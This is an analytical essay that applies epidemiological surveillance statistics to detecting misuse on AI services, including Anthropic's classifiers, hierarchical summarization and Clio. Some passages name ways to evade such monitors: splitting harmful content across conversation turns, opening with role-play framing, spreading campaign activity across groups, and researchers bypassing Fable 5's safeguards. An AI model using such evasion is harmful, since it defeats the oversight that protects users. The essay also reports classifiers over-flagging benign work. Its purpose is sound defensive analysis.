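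The likelihood ratio of WHO's definition barely changed, from 1.21 in the first two weeks to 1.23 afterwards. Its PPV still rose from 57% to 63%, because the share of samples with influenza rose from 52% to 58%. The change was larger among children under five. The share with influenza rose from 40% to 52%, and the definition also became better at separating influenza from other illnesses. Its diagnostic odds ratio (the likelihood ratio for meeting the definition divided by the ratio for not meeting it) nearly tripled. Soldevila and colleagues suggest that doctors became stricter about whom they swabbed once they knew of the epidemic. If so, some of the rise in the base rate came from the doctors' choice of patients and not from the spread of the virus.

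Staff at an AI company might behave the same way after a colleague uncovers a misuse campaign. They would probably review more of the accounts that resemble those in the campaign, and a larger share of the flags they checked would be correct, even if misuse across the service had not increased. This is an inference from the Catalan doctors' behavior, not a finding about AI companies.

### When more than the base rate changes

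Calculations such as the American one hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. In practice, people without influenza have a changing mix of other illnesses, some of which fit the ILI definition better than others.

The Cambodian figures show how far the assumption can fail. In December, 68% of the enrolled patients met the ILI definition, the highest share of any month, although only 9.7% had influenza. The six-month average rates would have given 59%. Even if every influenza patient that month met the definition, about 65% of the others must have too, compared with an average of 57%. In the month with the fewest ILI patients, the share was 43%, which the average rates could not produce at any base rate because they would flag at least 57% of any group. Kasper and colleagues took the mismatch between ILI and influenza as a sign that other pathogens were contributing.

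The causes of influenza-like illness (ILI) vary by place and year. In South Africa between 2013 and 2015, rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, accounted for more illness among outpatients with ILI than influenza did, according to *The national burden of influenza‐like illness and severe respiratory illness*. SARS-CoV-2 has since become a major cause. *Decomposing Influenza-Like Illness* (2026) estimates that it caused an average of 35% of ILI cases in 12 European countries from October 2021 to April 2026, and that pathogens other than influenza, SARS-CoV-2 and RSV caused 45%. The mixture changed from week to week, and influenza was dominant only during its seasonal peaks.

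In an extreme case there is no influenza at all. *Respiratory syncytial virus in pediatric influenza‐like illness cases in Lombardy, Northern Italy* covers seven winters, including 2020–2021, the first full winter of the COVID-19 pandemic. About 5% of the region's population had ILI that winter, nearly a third of the share in the worst of the seven winters. Laboratories tested 519 of these patients and found no influenza. PPV was zero or nearly zero, and a more sensitive definition could not have raised it.

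A sign can become less informative even if it stays equally common among people with influenza, because it can become more common among everyone else. The Belgian doctors asked whether patients had been in contact with someone who had a flu-like illness. Among patients with influenza, 39% had such a contact outside epidemics and 38% during them. Among patients without influenza, the share rose from 17% to 33%, presumably because sick relatives and colleagues are common during an epidemic. The likelihood ratio therefore fell from about 2.2 to 1.15. A doctor who had learned to rely on this sign outside epidemics would have given it too much weight during one.

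*Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype* (Miljković, Patić and colleagues, 2025) found that both sensitivity and specificity changed between two influenza seasons. Five family doctors in Novi Sad, Serbia, enrolled patients aged 15 or over who had at least one of a long list of symptoms. In 2022–23, 83 of 679 patients (12.2%) had influenza, compared with 29 of 755 (3.8%) in 2023–24. Each cell in the table gives the 2022–23 figure and then the 2023–24 figure. The last two figures for the ECDC definition are calculated here from the published counts.

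| Sign | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fever (including feverishness) | 88%, 93% | 77%, 62% | 3.9, 2.5 | 35%, 9% |
| Cough | 86%, 100% | 47%, 14% | 1.6, 1.2 | 18%, 4% |
| Chills | 65%, 21% | 81%, 81% | 3.4, 1.1 | 32%, 4% |
| ECDC definition of ILI | 76%, 69% | 75%, 71% | 3.0, 2.4 | 29%, 9% |

Fever's PPV fell from 35% to 9% for two reasons, which can be separated with the odds formula. If fever had kept its likelihood ratio of 3.9, the lower base rate alone would have reduced PPV to 13%. The rest of the drop came from a lower likelihood ratio, because fever had become more common among patients without influenza. The lower base rate was the larger cause, but a forecast that adjusted only for it would have overestimated PPV by almost half.

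Chills lost nearly all their value for a different reason. Far fewer influenza patients had them in the second season (6 of 29) than in the first (54 of 83). The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the virus may explain part of it. Going by the published percentages, the subtype A(H3N2) caused 11 of the 83 infections in the first season and 19 of the 29 in the second. In the first season, 45% of patients with that subtype had chills, compared with 78% of those with influenza B. Miljković and colleagues also caution that SARS-CoV-2 was circulating in both seasons and that the low number of influenza cases affected their estimates.

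ECDC's definition, which accepts any of several symptoms, was steadier than cough or chills alone. It flagged 214 patients in the first season and 227 in the second, or 32% and 30% of those enrolled. The number of flagged patients with influenza fell from 63 to 20. Judged by flags alone, the two seasons would have looked alike, but the swabs showed much less influenza in the second. A steady number of flags on an AI service would be similarly weak evidence that the amount of misuse was steady.

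### The same arithmetic when cases are very rare

Except for the winter without influenza in Lombardy, the measured base rates in these studies lie between about 3% and 64%. Misuse campaigns probably involve a far smaller share of an AI service's accounts. The table below applies one rule to 10 million people or accounts at four base rates. The rule has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90, so a flag from it is much stronger evidence than a match with any of the ILI definitions.

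| Base rate | True cases | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 3,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 70,000 | 97.5% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

The last row could describe an AI service with 10 million accounts, 100 of which take part in misuse campaigns. The rule flags 90 of those 100, along with about 100,000 innocent accounts. All these numbers are invented, and the two error rates are not the measured performance of any AI misuse detector.

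The number of false flags hardly changes from the second row to the last, because nearly all the accounts are innocent in each case and the rule flags 1% of them. PPV falls because there are fewer true cases to find. Even in the last row, a flagged account is 90 times as likely to belong to a campaign as an account chosen at random. Someone who reads only the flagged accounts can skip 99% of accounts and still find 90 of the 100 campaign accounts, but they would have to read about 1,100 innocent accounts for each one they find.

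Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a rule that caught all 100 accounts would add only ten true flags to a total of about 100,000. For half its flags to be right, the original rule could flag only about 90 innocent accounts out of 10 million, a false-positive rate of roughly 9 in a million instead of 1 in 100. A rate that low is also difficult to measure. A company that tested the rule on 100,000 accounts known to be innocent would expect about one false flag, too few to tell whether the true rate was 9 in a million or several times higher.

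In Cambodia, other viruses raised the share of non-influenza patients who met the definition to at least eight percentage points above the six-month average in December. On the hypothetical AI service, a much smaller rise in the false-positive rate, from 1% to 1.1%, would produce 10,000 additional false flags, more than a hundred times the number of true flags.

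## How a real rise in flags is told from ordinary variation

When most flags are false, their count can reveal a change only if the number of false flags is predictable. An analyst therefore needs to know how many flags to expect and how much the count usually varies. This variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a count and the average.

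Joshi, in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring*, describes the rule that most alarm systems follow. The system predicts a value, subtracts it from the observed one, divides the difference by the standard deviation, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold such as 3:

z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

If the counts follow a bell curve, ordinary variation pushes z above 3 about once in 740 tests. Alarm methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected count and the standard deviation.

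### The American baseline

Each week CDC compares the national share of visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) with a baseline. Its analysts first pick out the weeks when little influenza was circulating. These are runs of two or more weeks in which each week supplied less than 2% of the season's positive specimens from public health laboratories. The analysts then average the ILI share over such weeks in the three most recent seasons and add two standard deviations:

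baseline = mean share in non-influenza weeks + 2 × standard deviation

CDC's baseline for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%, which is the top of the range it expects in quiet weeks, not the middle. The table shows the start of that season, using CDC's weekly data. The last column weights each state by its population.

| Week ending (2025) | ILI visits | All visits | ILI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 15 | 56,532 | 2,585,117 | 2.3% |
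| November 22 | 65,855 | 2,644,889 | 2.5% |
| November 29 | 70,093 | 2,282,577 | 3.0% |
| December 6 | 86,684 | 2,612,522 | 3.3% |
| December 13 | 113,462 | 2,640,726 | 4.1% |
| December 20 | 170,653 | 2,727,527 | 6.0% |
| December 27 | 206,056 | 2,412,639 | 8.2% |

The share passed 3.1% in the week ending December 6. The early figure for that week was only 3.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years*, but late reports raised it. They also raised the count for the week ending November 29, from 68,779 ILI visits in an earlier CDC release to 70,418 in a later one. Even a 2% revision can change whether a share near the threshold counts as an alarm.

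The right threshold varies by place. CDC's regional baselines for 2025–26 ranged from 2.0% for Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska to 4.5% for the region that includes New York and New Jersey, so a share of 3% would have been above the baseline in Iowa's region but below it in New York's. CDC also assigns each state one of 13 activity levels, based on how many standard deviations its current share is above its own average for quiet weeks. "High" starts at about six standard deviations. According to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), 30 states had high or very high levels in the latest weekly report, up from 17 a week earlier.

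When the threshold is passed, CDC can tell that respiratory illness has risen above its quiet-season range, but not how bad the season will be. The 2026–27 season began unusually early. Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that the national ILI share had reached 3.2% by mid-November, the highest for that week since 2022. CDC cautioned later that month that an early start does not necessarily lead to a higher peak.

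CDC can build this baseline only because laboratories identify the quiet weeks. An AI provider has no comparable record of weeks without misuse, so it would have to estimate the expected number of flags from weeks that may contain undetected campaigns. Counting flags can reveal a campaign that starts or grows, but it would miss one that stayed the same size through all of those weeks, because that campaign's flags would be part of the baseline.

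### A seasonal curve and a running total

CDC's ILI baseline is the same in July as in January, although other respiratory infections are also more common in winter. In 1963 Robert Serfling, a statistician at CDC, published a method that lets the expected level follow the seasons. He applied it to deaths from pneumonia and influenza, but it works for any seasonal count or share. In its usual form, the expected value in week t is:

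expected share = a + b × t + c × cos(2πt ÷ 52) + d × sin(2πt ÷ 52)

Here a is the average level, b is a long-term trend, and c and d set the height and timing of a yearly wave. Analysts estimate these four numbers from past weeks, leaving out epidemics so that they don't raise the expected level. A common alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the curve, and about one ordinary week in twenty exceeds it.

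Suppose the fit gives a = 2.0%, c = 0.7%, and zero for b and d, with t counted from the start of January. The expected share is then 2.7% in early January and 1.3% in early July. If the standard deviation around the curve is 0.2 percentage points, the alarm thresholds are about 3.0% and 1.6%. A share of 2.2% would therefore raise an alarm in July but not in January. Under a flat threshold of 3.1%, the July share would have to more than double to raise an alarm. However, the method needs several years of comparable data, which a new AI product does not have.

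Both of these methods judge each week separately, so they can miss a modest rise that lasts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead carries the excess forward from one day or week to the next:

S today = S yesterday + z today − k, or 0 if that is negative

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops small fluctuations from adding up. S triggers an alarm when it passes a limit, often 4 or 5. In the hypothetical example below, a service expects 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of 10. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 4.

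| Day | Flags | z | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 104 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 113 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 118 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 121 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

No single day comes near the 130 flags that a threshold of three standard deviations would require, but the running total raises an alarm on day 6. If the counts follow a bell curve and the days are independent, this CUSUM takes about 8 days on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while the single-day rule takes about 44. The CUSUM also gives more false alarms, about one every 340 days compared with one every 740 for the single-day rule. Slow growth in harmless use will also eventually push the total over the limit unless the analyst keeps updating the expected count.

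### False alarms across thousands of counts

A threshold of three standard deviations produces about one false alarm every two years on a single count tested daily. Health agencies and AI companies watch many counts at once, and an analyst who tests 10,000 of them every day should expect 13 or 14 false alarms a day. If five of the counts contain a real event and the rule catches four, fewer than a quarter of that day's alarms are right. As with flags, the share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate, which in this example is five real events in 10,000 counts.

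The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects US public health data, ran into this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Joshi, who worked on the group's alarm system, explains that flagging 1% of several million data points yields more than 10,000 alarms, far too many for the staff to investigate. The group tried flagging one point in 10,000 instead, but its data streams often had only a few hundred past values, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 value looks like. A common formula for setting thresholds missed important events in streams that it fitted badly, and adjusting hundreds of streams by hand was tedious, so the group turned the alarms off.

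The staff had also lost trust in the alarms. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that when reviewers found nothing interesting among the day's alarms, they could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong. They went back to browsing charts by hand, guided partly by the news, and missed events in smaller regions.

Delphi's replacement ranks up to five million data points a day by how far each one departs from its expected value, instead of using an alarm threshold. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the entries no longer seem worth reviewing. In a three-month evaluation, they recorded events 54 times as fast as with the earlier deployed system and five times as fast as with a basic prototype of the ranking. Sessions that used to produce one or two events now produced up to 49.

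The figure of 54 compares ranking with charts that reviewers browsed by hand, not with working alarms. There were only three reviewers, and the events they recorded included data errors as well as outbreaks. The evaluation measured how fast they recorded events, not what share of all real events they found, so the system's sensitivity is unknown. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues acknowledge in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* that events that never reached a reviewer were far more common than events that a reviewer misjudged. In about 14% of recorded events, the cause was a data point near the one the system had ranked, so a person still had to find the source. The evaluation is still good evidence that ranking makes better use of scarce attention.

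That gap is common. Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems*, drawing on their work for England's surveillance service. To calculate the sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) of alarms, an evaluator needs a complete list of the real events, which nobody has for most kinds of event. For instance, laboratory data don't explain some autumn rises in respiratory illness. If those rises were real outbreaks that nobody confirmed, an evaluator would wrongly count the alarms they caused as false.

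Researchers can work around the missing list by adding simulated outbreaks to real past data and checking which ones the algorithm detects. The results depend on assumptions, such as how many sick people would seek care. An AI provider could similarly add flags from a simulated campaign to its past weekly counts, but it would have to guess how the campaign's accounts would behave.

### The smallest campaign that a count can reveal

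A simple version of that test applies to the hypothetical AI service, whose rule flagged about 100,000 innocent accounts and 90 that belonged to campaigns. Suppose the rule runs once a week and the campaigns are new, so their 90 flags add to the usual 100,000. If innocent flags arise independently, the variance of the weekly count (the square of the standard deviation) equals its average, so the standard deviation is the square root of 100,000, or about 316. The 90 extra flags are less than a third of that, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in the total. An alarm set at three standard deviations would require about 950 extra flags.

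Even that is optimistic, because innocent flags do not arise independently. A school holiday, a news story or an update to the model can change the behavior of many accounts in the same week. If such causes make the background vary by 5%, the standard deviation is about 5,000, and a campaign would have to add about 15,000 flags. At 90% sensitivity, that means nearly 17,000 accounts. A larger service would have the same problem, because these shared causes would still make its background vary by 5%, even though chance variation would be smaller relative to the total.

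A provider can detect a real rise much better by dividing its flags into groups, perhaps by product, country or topic. The table shows how many extra flags a group needs to reach three standard deviations.

| Usual flags per week | Extra flags needed, chance alone | Extra flags needed, with 5% variation added |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 949 | 15,030 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 177 |
| 100 | 30 | 34 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

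Ninety extra flags that go unnoticed in the total would be obvious in a group that normally has four. They would also stand out in a group that normally has 100, but not in one that normally has 1,000.

Dividing the flags brings back the problem of many counts. If 100,000 flags are split into 25,000 groups averaging four each, chance alone would push about 71 groups to 11 or more flags in an ordinary week, which is more than three standard deviations above the average. Raising the threshold to 15 would cut this to about one false alarm every two weeks, and a group with 94 flags would still be far above it. For small groups, then, a modest increase in the threshold removes most false alarms with little loss of detection.

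Real counts are likely to vary more than this. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the variance of their AI incident data was 12 to 14 times the average, whereas pure chance would make the two equal. Their data came from news reports, and nobody has published a comparable figure for misuse flags. If a group that averages four flags varied as much, its standard deviation would be about 7 instead of 2. A rise of three standard deviations would then be about 22 extra flags, and 90 would still stand out.

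The calculation assumes that the campaign's accounts are in the same group. Ninety extra flags spread evenly over 90 groups would raise each group's count from four to five, which often happens by chance. The provider therefore has to choose groups that match how campaigns operate, for example by grouping similar conversations. An operator who knows the groups can try to spread activity across them.

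### Growing use and changing products

These examples all assume that the service stays the same size, but an AI service can grow quickly. If the hypothetical service gains 500,000 ordinary accounts, the rule flags 5,000 more innocent ones, over fifty times the number of campaign accounts it catches. Dividing the number of flags by the number of accounts removes this effect, since the flagged share stays at 1%.

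A share can mislead too, because it can rise when total visits fall. In the United States, the unweighted share of visits for influenza-like illness rose from 2.5% to 3.1% in the week of Thanksgiving 2025, but it would have been under 2.7% if total visits had held steady. Most of the rise came from a drop in visits for other reasons.

New products cause a similar distortion. Suppose the hypothetical service launches a tool for security testers, whose legitimate work looks like hacking, and the rule flags 10% of its 200,000 users. That adds 20,000 flags and raises the overall share from 1% to 1.18%. With a background that varies by 5%, the rise is about three and a half standard deviations, so the provider would get an alarm without any new misuse. A new product could also conceal a real increase elsewhere by lowering the overall share, for example if a million new users join through a homework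 app and the rule flags none of them.

CDC has a similar problem because different clinics report each week, and pediatric practices normally see more ILI than some others. For its state activity levels, CDC calculates a separate baseline for each provider with a long enough record. It gives newer providers the baseline for their type of practice, such as pediatrics or urgent care, and then combines the baselines of the providers that reported that week. An AI company could likewise compute an expected flag rate for each product and weight it by that week's use. In the example, it would expect 100,000 flags from the old accounts and 20,000 from the security tool, so there would be no alarm. This is harder in the first few weeks after a launch, because nobody yet knows that 10% is normal for the tool, and misuse that began with the launch would look like part of its ordinary level.

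### Epidemiological methods for AI incidents

Researchers have tried corrections of this kind on public records of AI incidents, though not on usage logs. Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Its counts can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because journalists are paying more attention. The researchers therefore adjusted for the delay between an incident and its report, divided by a measure of exposure (how much people use the system), and adjusted for media interest.

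They used the corrected series to assign each type of incident to one of six successive phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" here means that incidents persist at a stable level. The phases are meant to guide policy. For example, a rare type might need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one might justify mandatory reporting.

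California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles driven, which gave researchers a rare chance to check the method. The news-based series correlated only weakly with the official one (0.12). The two series put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Their kappa score was 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Abraham and colleagues concluded that this and all similar pipelines were "inadequate for risk determinations" when used alone, and proposed that panels of experts decide the phase, using the models as one input.

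The first half of that conclusion has much stronger evidence than the second. To show what experts could add, the researchers read the incident reports themselves and picked out three events that changed how many robotaxis were on California's roads. They did not test an independent panel against the official record. Their result accounting for miles driven is also tentative. Incident counts were flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. This would suggest that more driving, rather than worse driving, kept the count up, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

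The second case study, on deepfakes, had no official record to check against. Nobody knows how many people use deepfake software, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After the corrections, the model dated a lasting increase to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held under many different settings, and Abraham and colleagues regard it as a defensible input for diagnosis. However, a stable result can still be wrong, and the self-driving study, where results could be checked, showed that the general approach can fail.

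Some of that failure came from the news reports, so the same corrections might work on usage logs. An AI provider knows its own exposure and records each request as it happens. Publicity would still be a problem, since a news story about a way to trick a model probably leads many curious people to try it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* takes a simpler approach. It compares two periods and considers only whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure rose or fell, not the exact level of risk. A reporting bias that stays the same in both periods largely cancels out, which is also why a definition of influenza-like illness with constant sensitivity can track trends. The framework has four categories, leaving aside flat trends.

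| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Analysts use a fifth label, "unclassifiable", when the data cannot support a direction. They rely on direct measurements if these exist, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert estimates if neither is available. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts abstain.

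The framework's self-harm example shows why abstaining can be wise. It concerns conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, covering an estimated two conversations, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composite accounts presumably supplied nearly all of the 2025 total, so much of the apparent increase may reflect what organizations disclosed that year rather than a change in how chatbots behaved.

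## How broad flags on AI conversations are made and what they catch by mistake

The rule on the hypothetical AI service caught 90% of campaign accounts and flagged 1% of innocent ones. A real provider would first have to decide what such a rule should detect. Health agencies chose fever and cough because doctors knew how influenza usually affects patients. AI misuse has no agreed set of symptoms, and one provider may worry about fraud, hacking, propaganda and weapons at once.

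### What could serve as the symptom definition

A provider could define a misuse "syndrome" by topic, type of request, pattern of use, or a mixture of these. The definitions in the table are made-up examples.

| Basis | Example | Innocent users it would flag | Misuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Any conversation about computer security | Students, system administrators | Fraud, or hacking presented as ordinary programming |
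| Type of request | Code that breaks into a computer | Penetration testers | An attack split into harmless-looking steps |
| Pattern of use | A sudden burst of near-identical requests | Businesses that automate office work | A slow campaign spread over many accounts |
| Mixture | Security topic, automated use and a new account | A new security firm | A campaign run from stolen accounts |

CDC's definition of influenza-like illness (ILI) also combines signs, requiring a fever together with a cough or sore throat. Requiring a second sign helps less when innocent users often show both. Suppose 5% of 10 million innocent accounts discuss security and 4% run automated tasks. If the two were unrelated, 20,000 accounts would do both. Programmers often do both, so the real number would probably be larger. The second requirement also lowers sensitivity. If 80% of campaign accounts show each sign, and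 the signs are unrelated, only 64% show both.

A rule that flags any security-related automation is broad, like the definition of influenza-like illness (ILI). It would flag an administrator who scans the company's own servers every night as well as an attacker who scans someone else's. It would still miss a romance scam, which involves no security work. A narrow rule flags only a known attack signature, such as the wording of a prompt from an earlier attack or a piece of known malware. It would flag very few innocent users, but it would also miss new attacks. Signatures can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it.

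Reports of child sexual abuse material are a rare case where counts are available for both narrow and broad rules. Anthropic uses a narrow rule that compares uploaded files with a database of known material, and a broader classifier that looks for material not in the database. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases. Database matches produced 12,614 of them, and the classifier produced another 2,018 that matching alone would have missed. For fraud or hacking, where an attacker can easily reword a request, a list of known examples would probably catch a much smaller share.

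The closest thing to a written case definition is a list Anthropic published for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
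| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow |

The list does not cover web scraping or fraud that involves no hacking, although separate classifiers cover some of these activities. Even a detailed list cannot reliably separate legitimate from harmful requests in the high-risk category. Anthropic explains that they differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, which the text of a request may not show.

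A provider can ask for that information. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who establish their identity and describe their work can get access with fewer blocks. WHO's old influenza definition similarly excluded patients who had another diagnosis to explain their symptoms. Such exclusions make counts harder to compare over time, because the number of flags would fall as more professionals enrolled, even if attackers changed nothing. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the program's earlier help page, warned that even approved users might find legitimate work blocked.

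### Scoring one exchange

Providers traditionally apply such a definition with a classifier, a model that reads one exchange (a request, a response, or both) and scores it. The provider sets a threshold and flags every exchange that scores above it. Some systems have two stages, including the one in Claude Opus 5, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On every request, a probe examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags something, a second model judges the input and output. The checks include files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger a flag with a document that someone else wrote.

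Lowering the threshold for flagging a request catches more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately flags some requests that it considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

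Within weeks, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. But the company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time cannot use information from the others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks from language models, tested such a classifier on harmful conversations of several turns. It detected 51.1% of them after the first turn and 97.8% by the third. First-turn detection was lowest for conversations that opened with a harmless role-play framing, because the first turn did not reveal their purpose. According to the paper, a user could still evade detection by spreading harmful content so thinly across turns that none reaches the threshold.

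Longer conversations also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations that last 20 exchanges. The real figure would be lower, because exchanges within a conversation resemble one another and mistakes would cluster. A provider that quotes a false-positive rate still has to state whether it applies to exchanges, conversations or accounts.

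The classifier's mistakes in the biology study followed a pattern. The three proteins it wrongly flagged all have legitimate uses but come from organisms or processes associated with harm. One is a protein from tick saliva that researchers use to study blood clotting, another is an antimicrobial protein from a bacterium, and the third is a bacterial protein of interest in research on inflammation. Medicine has many such cases. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom.

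### Summarizing what one user does

Some misuse does not show in any single exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that sees only one click cannot tell which, but someone who saw a few hundred of the user's requests probably could.

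Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization for this problem when it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It described the four-step method in February 2025.

1. A model condenses each exchange, which can be as long as a book, into a summary of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The summary records what the user seems to want and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that person's overall use. The report cites exchanges that illustrate each pattern.
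3. The model assigns a level of harm, guided by written definitions and examples.
4. Staff read the reports selected for review. If a report looks worrying, they check the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's others.

The model also has instructions to flag obviously harmful use that the written definitions do not mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. These instructions help in finding new kinds of misuse but make the flags less suitable for tracking trends, since the range of uses that count as harmful can change from week to week.

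Staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original exchanges. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough to do so. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of flags that were correct. Sumers and colleagues also compared the model's harm levels with reviewers' decisions, but they did not publish the results.

Even a low error rate in summaries matters more for some users than for others. If 4% of summaries are not accurate enough, a report on 200 exchanges includes about eight poor ones. The report would still reveal a click farm, because the same behavior appears in nearly every summary. But it could miss a single dangerous request among 199 harmless ones if that request's summary is one of the eight.

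Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behavior Sumers and colleagues reported was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They took this as a sign that existing safeguards were working, and noted that Claude regularly refused prohibited tasks. But the published results cannot rule out that the system missed more serious misuse.

Outsiders cannot easily test the method because Anthropic withholds the exact prompt so that the summarizer is harder to attack. Health agencies publish their case definitions word for word, which allowed researchers in France and Catalonia to compare the WHO and ECDC definitions. Unlike influenza, fraudsters can respond to a published definition by changing their own prompts.

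### Grouping conversations from many users

A report on one user can still miss a campaign that divides its work among forty accounts. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for similarities across users. It converts a short description of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into groups, and a model arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

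In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, *Clio* assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To protect privacy, Clio's research runs discard groups below a minimum size. Its safety runs do not apply this minimum, so they do not automatically discard small campaigns, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

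In September 2024, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Marketing staff ask for keywords every day, so even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would not have flagged them. Investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and removed them. Some of the campaigns Clio found also varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text.

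Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics, voting or democratic participation, then used Clio to group them. Many of the groups were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Staff examined the suspicious groups more closely and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. The broad topic filter would have been nearly useless for judging individual users, but it narrowed the traffic to a set in which staff could look for unusual groups.

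Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and researchers compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in average concern accounted for about half (0.71²) of the variation in flag rates between groups.

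That is fairly good agreement, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the laboratory tests in the influenza studies. The *Clio* comparison used Claude's scores as the truth, which is closer to checking one symptom definition against another. Group averages can also hide errors. If a group contains ten harmful conversations and a classifier flags ten harmless ones instead, its flag rate matches the true rate of harmful conversations even though every flag is wrong.

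The disagreements were more informative than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged job seekers who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the kind of personal details that appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security, networking and web scraping, Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a character's sword could do, and users choosing a profile picture.

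The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit just as they prohibit the original. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages would equal the classifiers' sensitivity only if every conversation in each group broke the rules, which Anthropic did not establish. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

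Clio has the opposite weakness to a classifier. The Clio paper states that the system cannot find a single case of extreme misuse, however serious, because it needs a pattern across many conversations. The paper also warns that the system cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, and that its clustering method, k-means, may place rare topics in unsuitable groups. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it did not take automatic action against users based on these groups.

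### Changes since Clio

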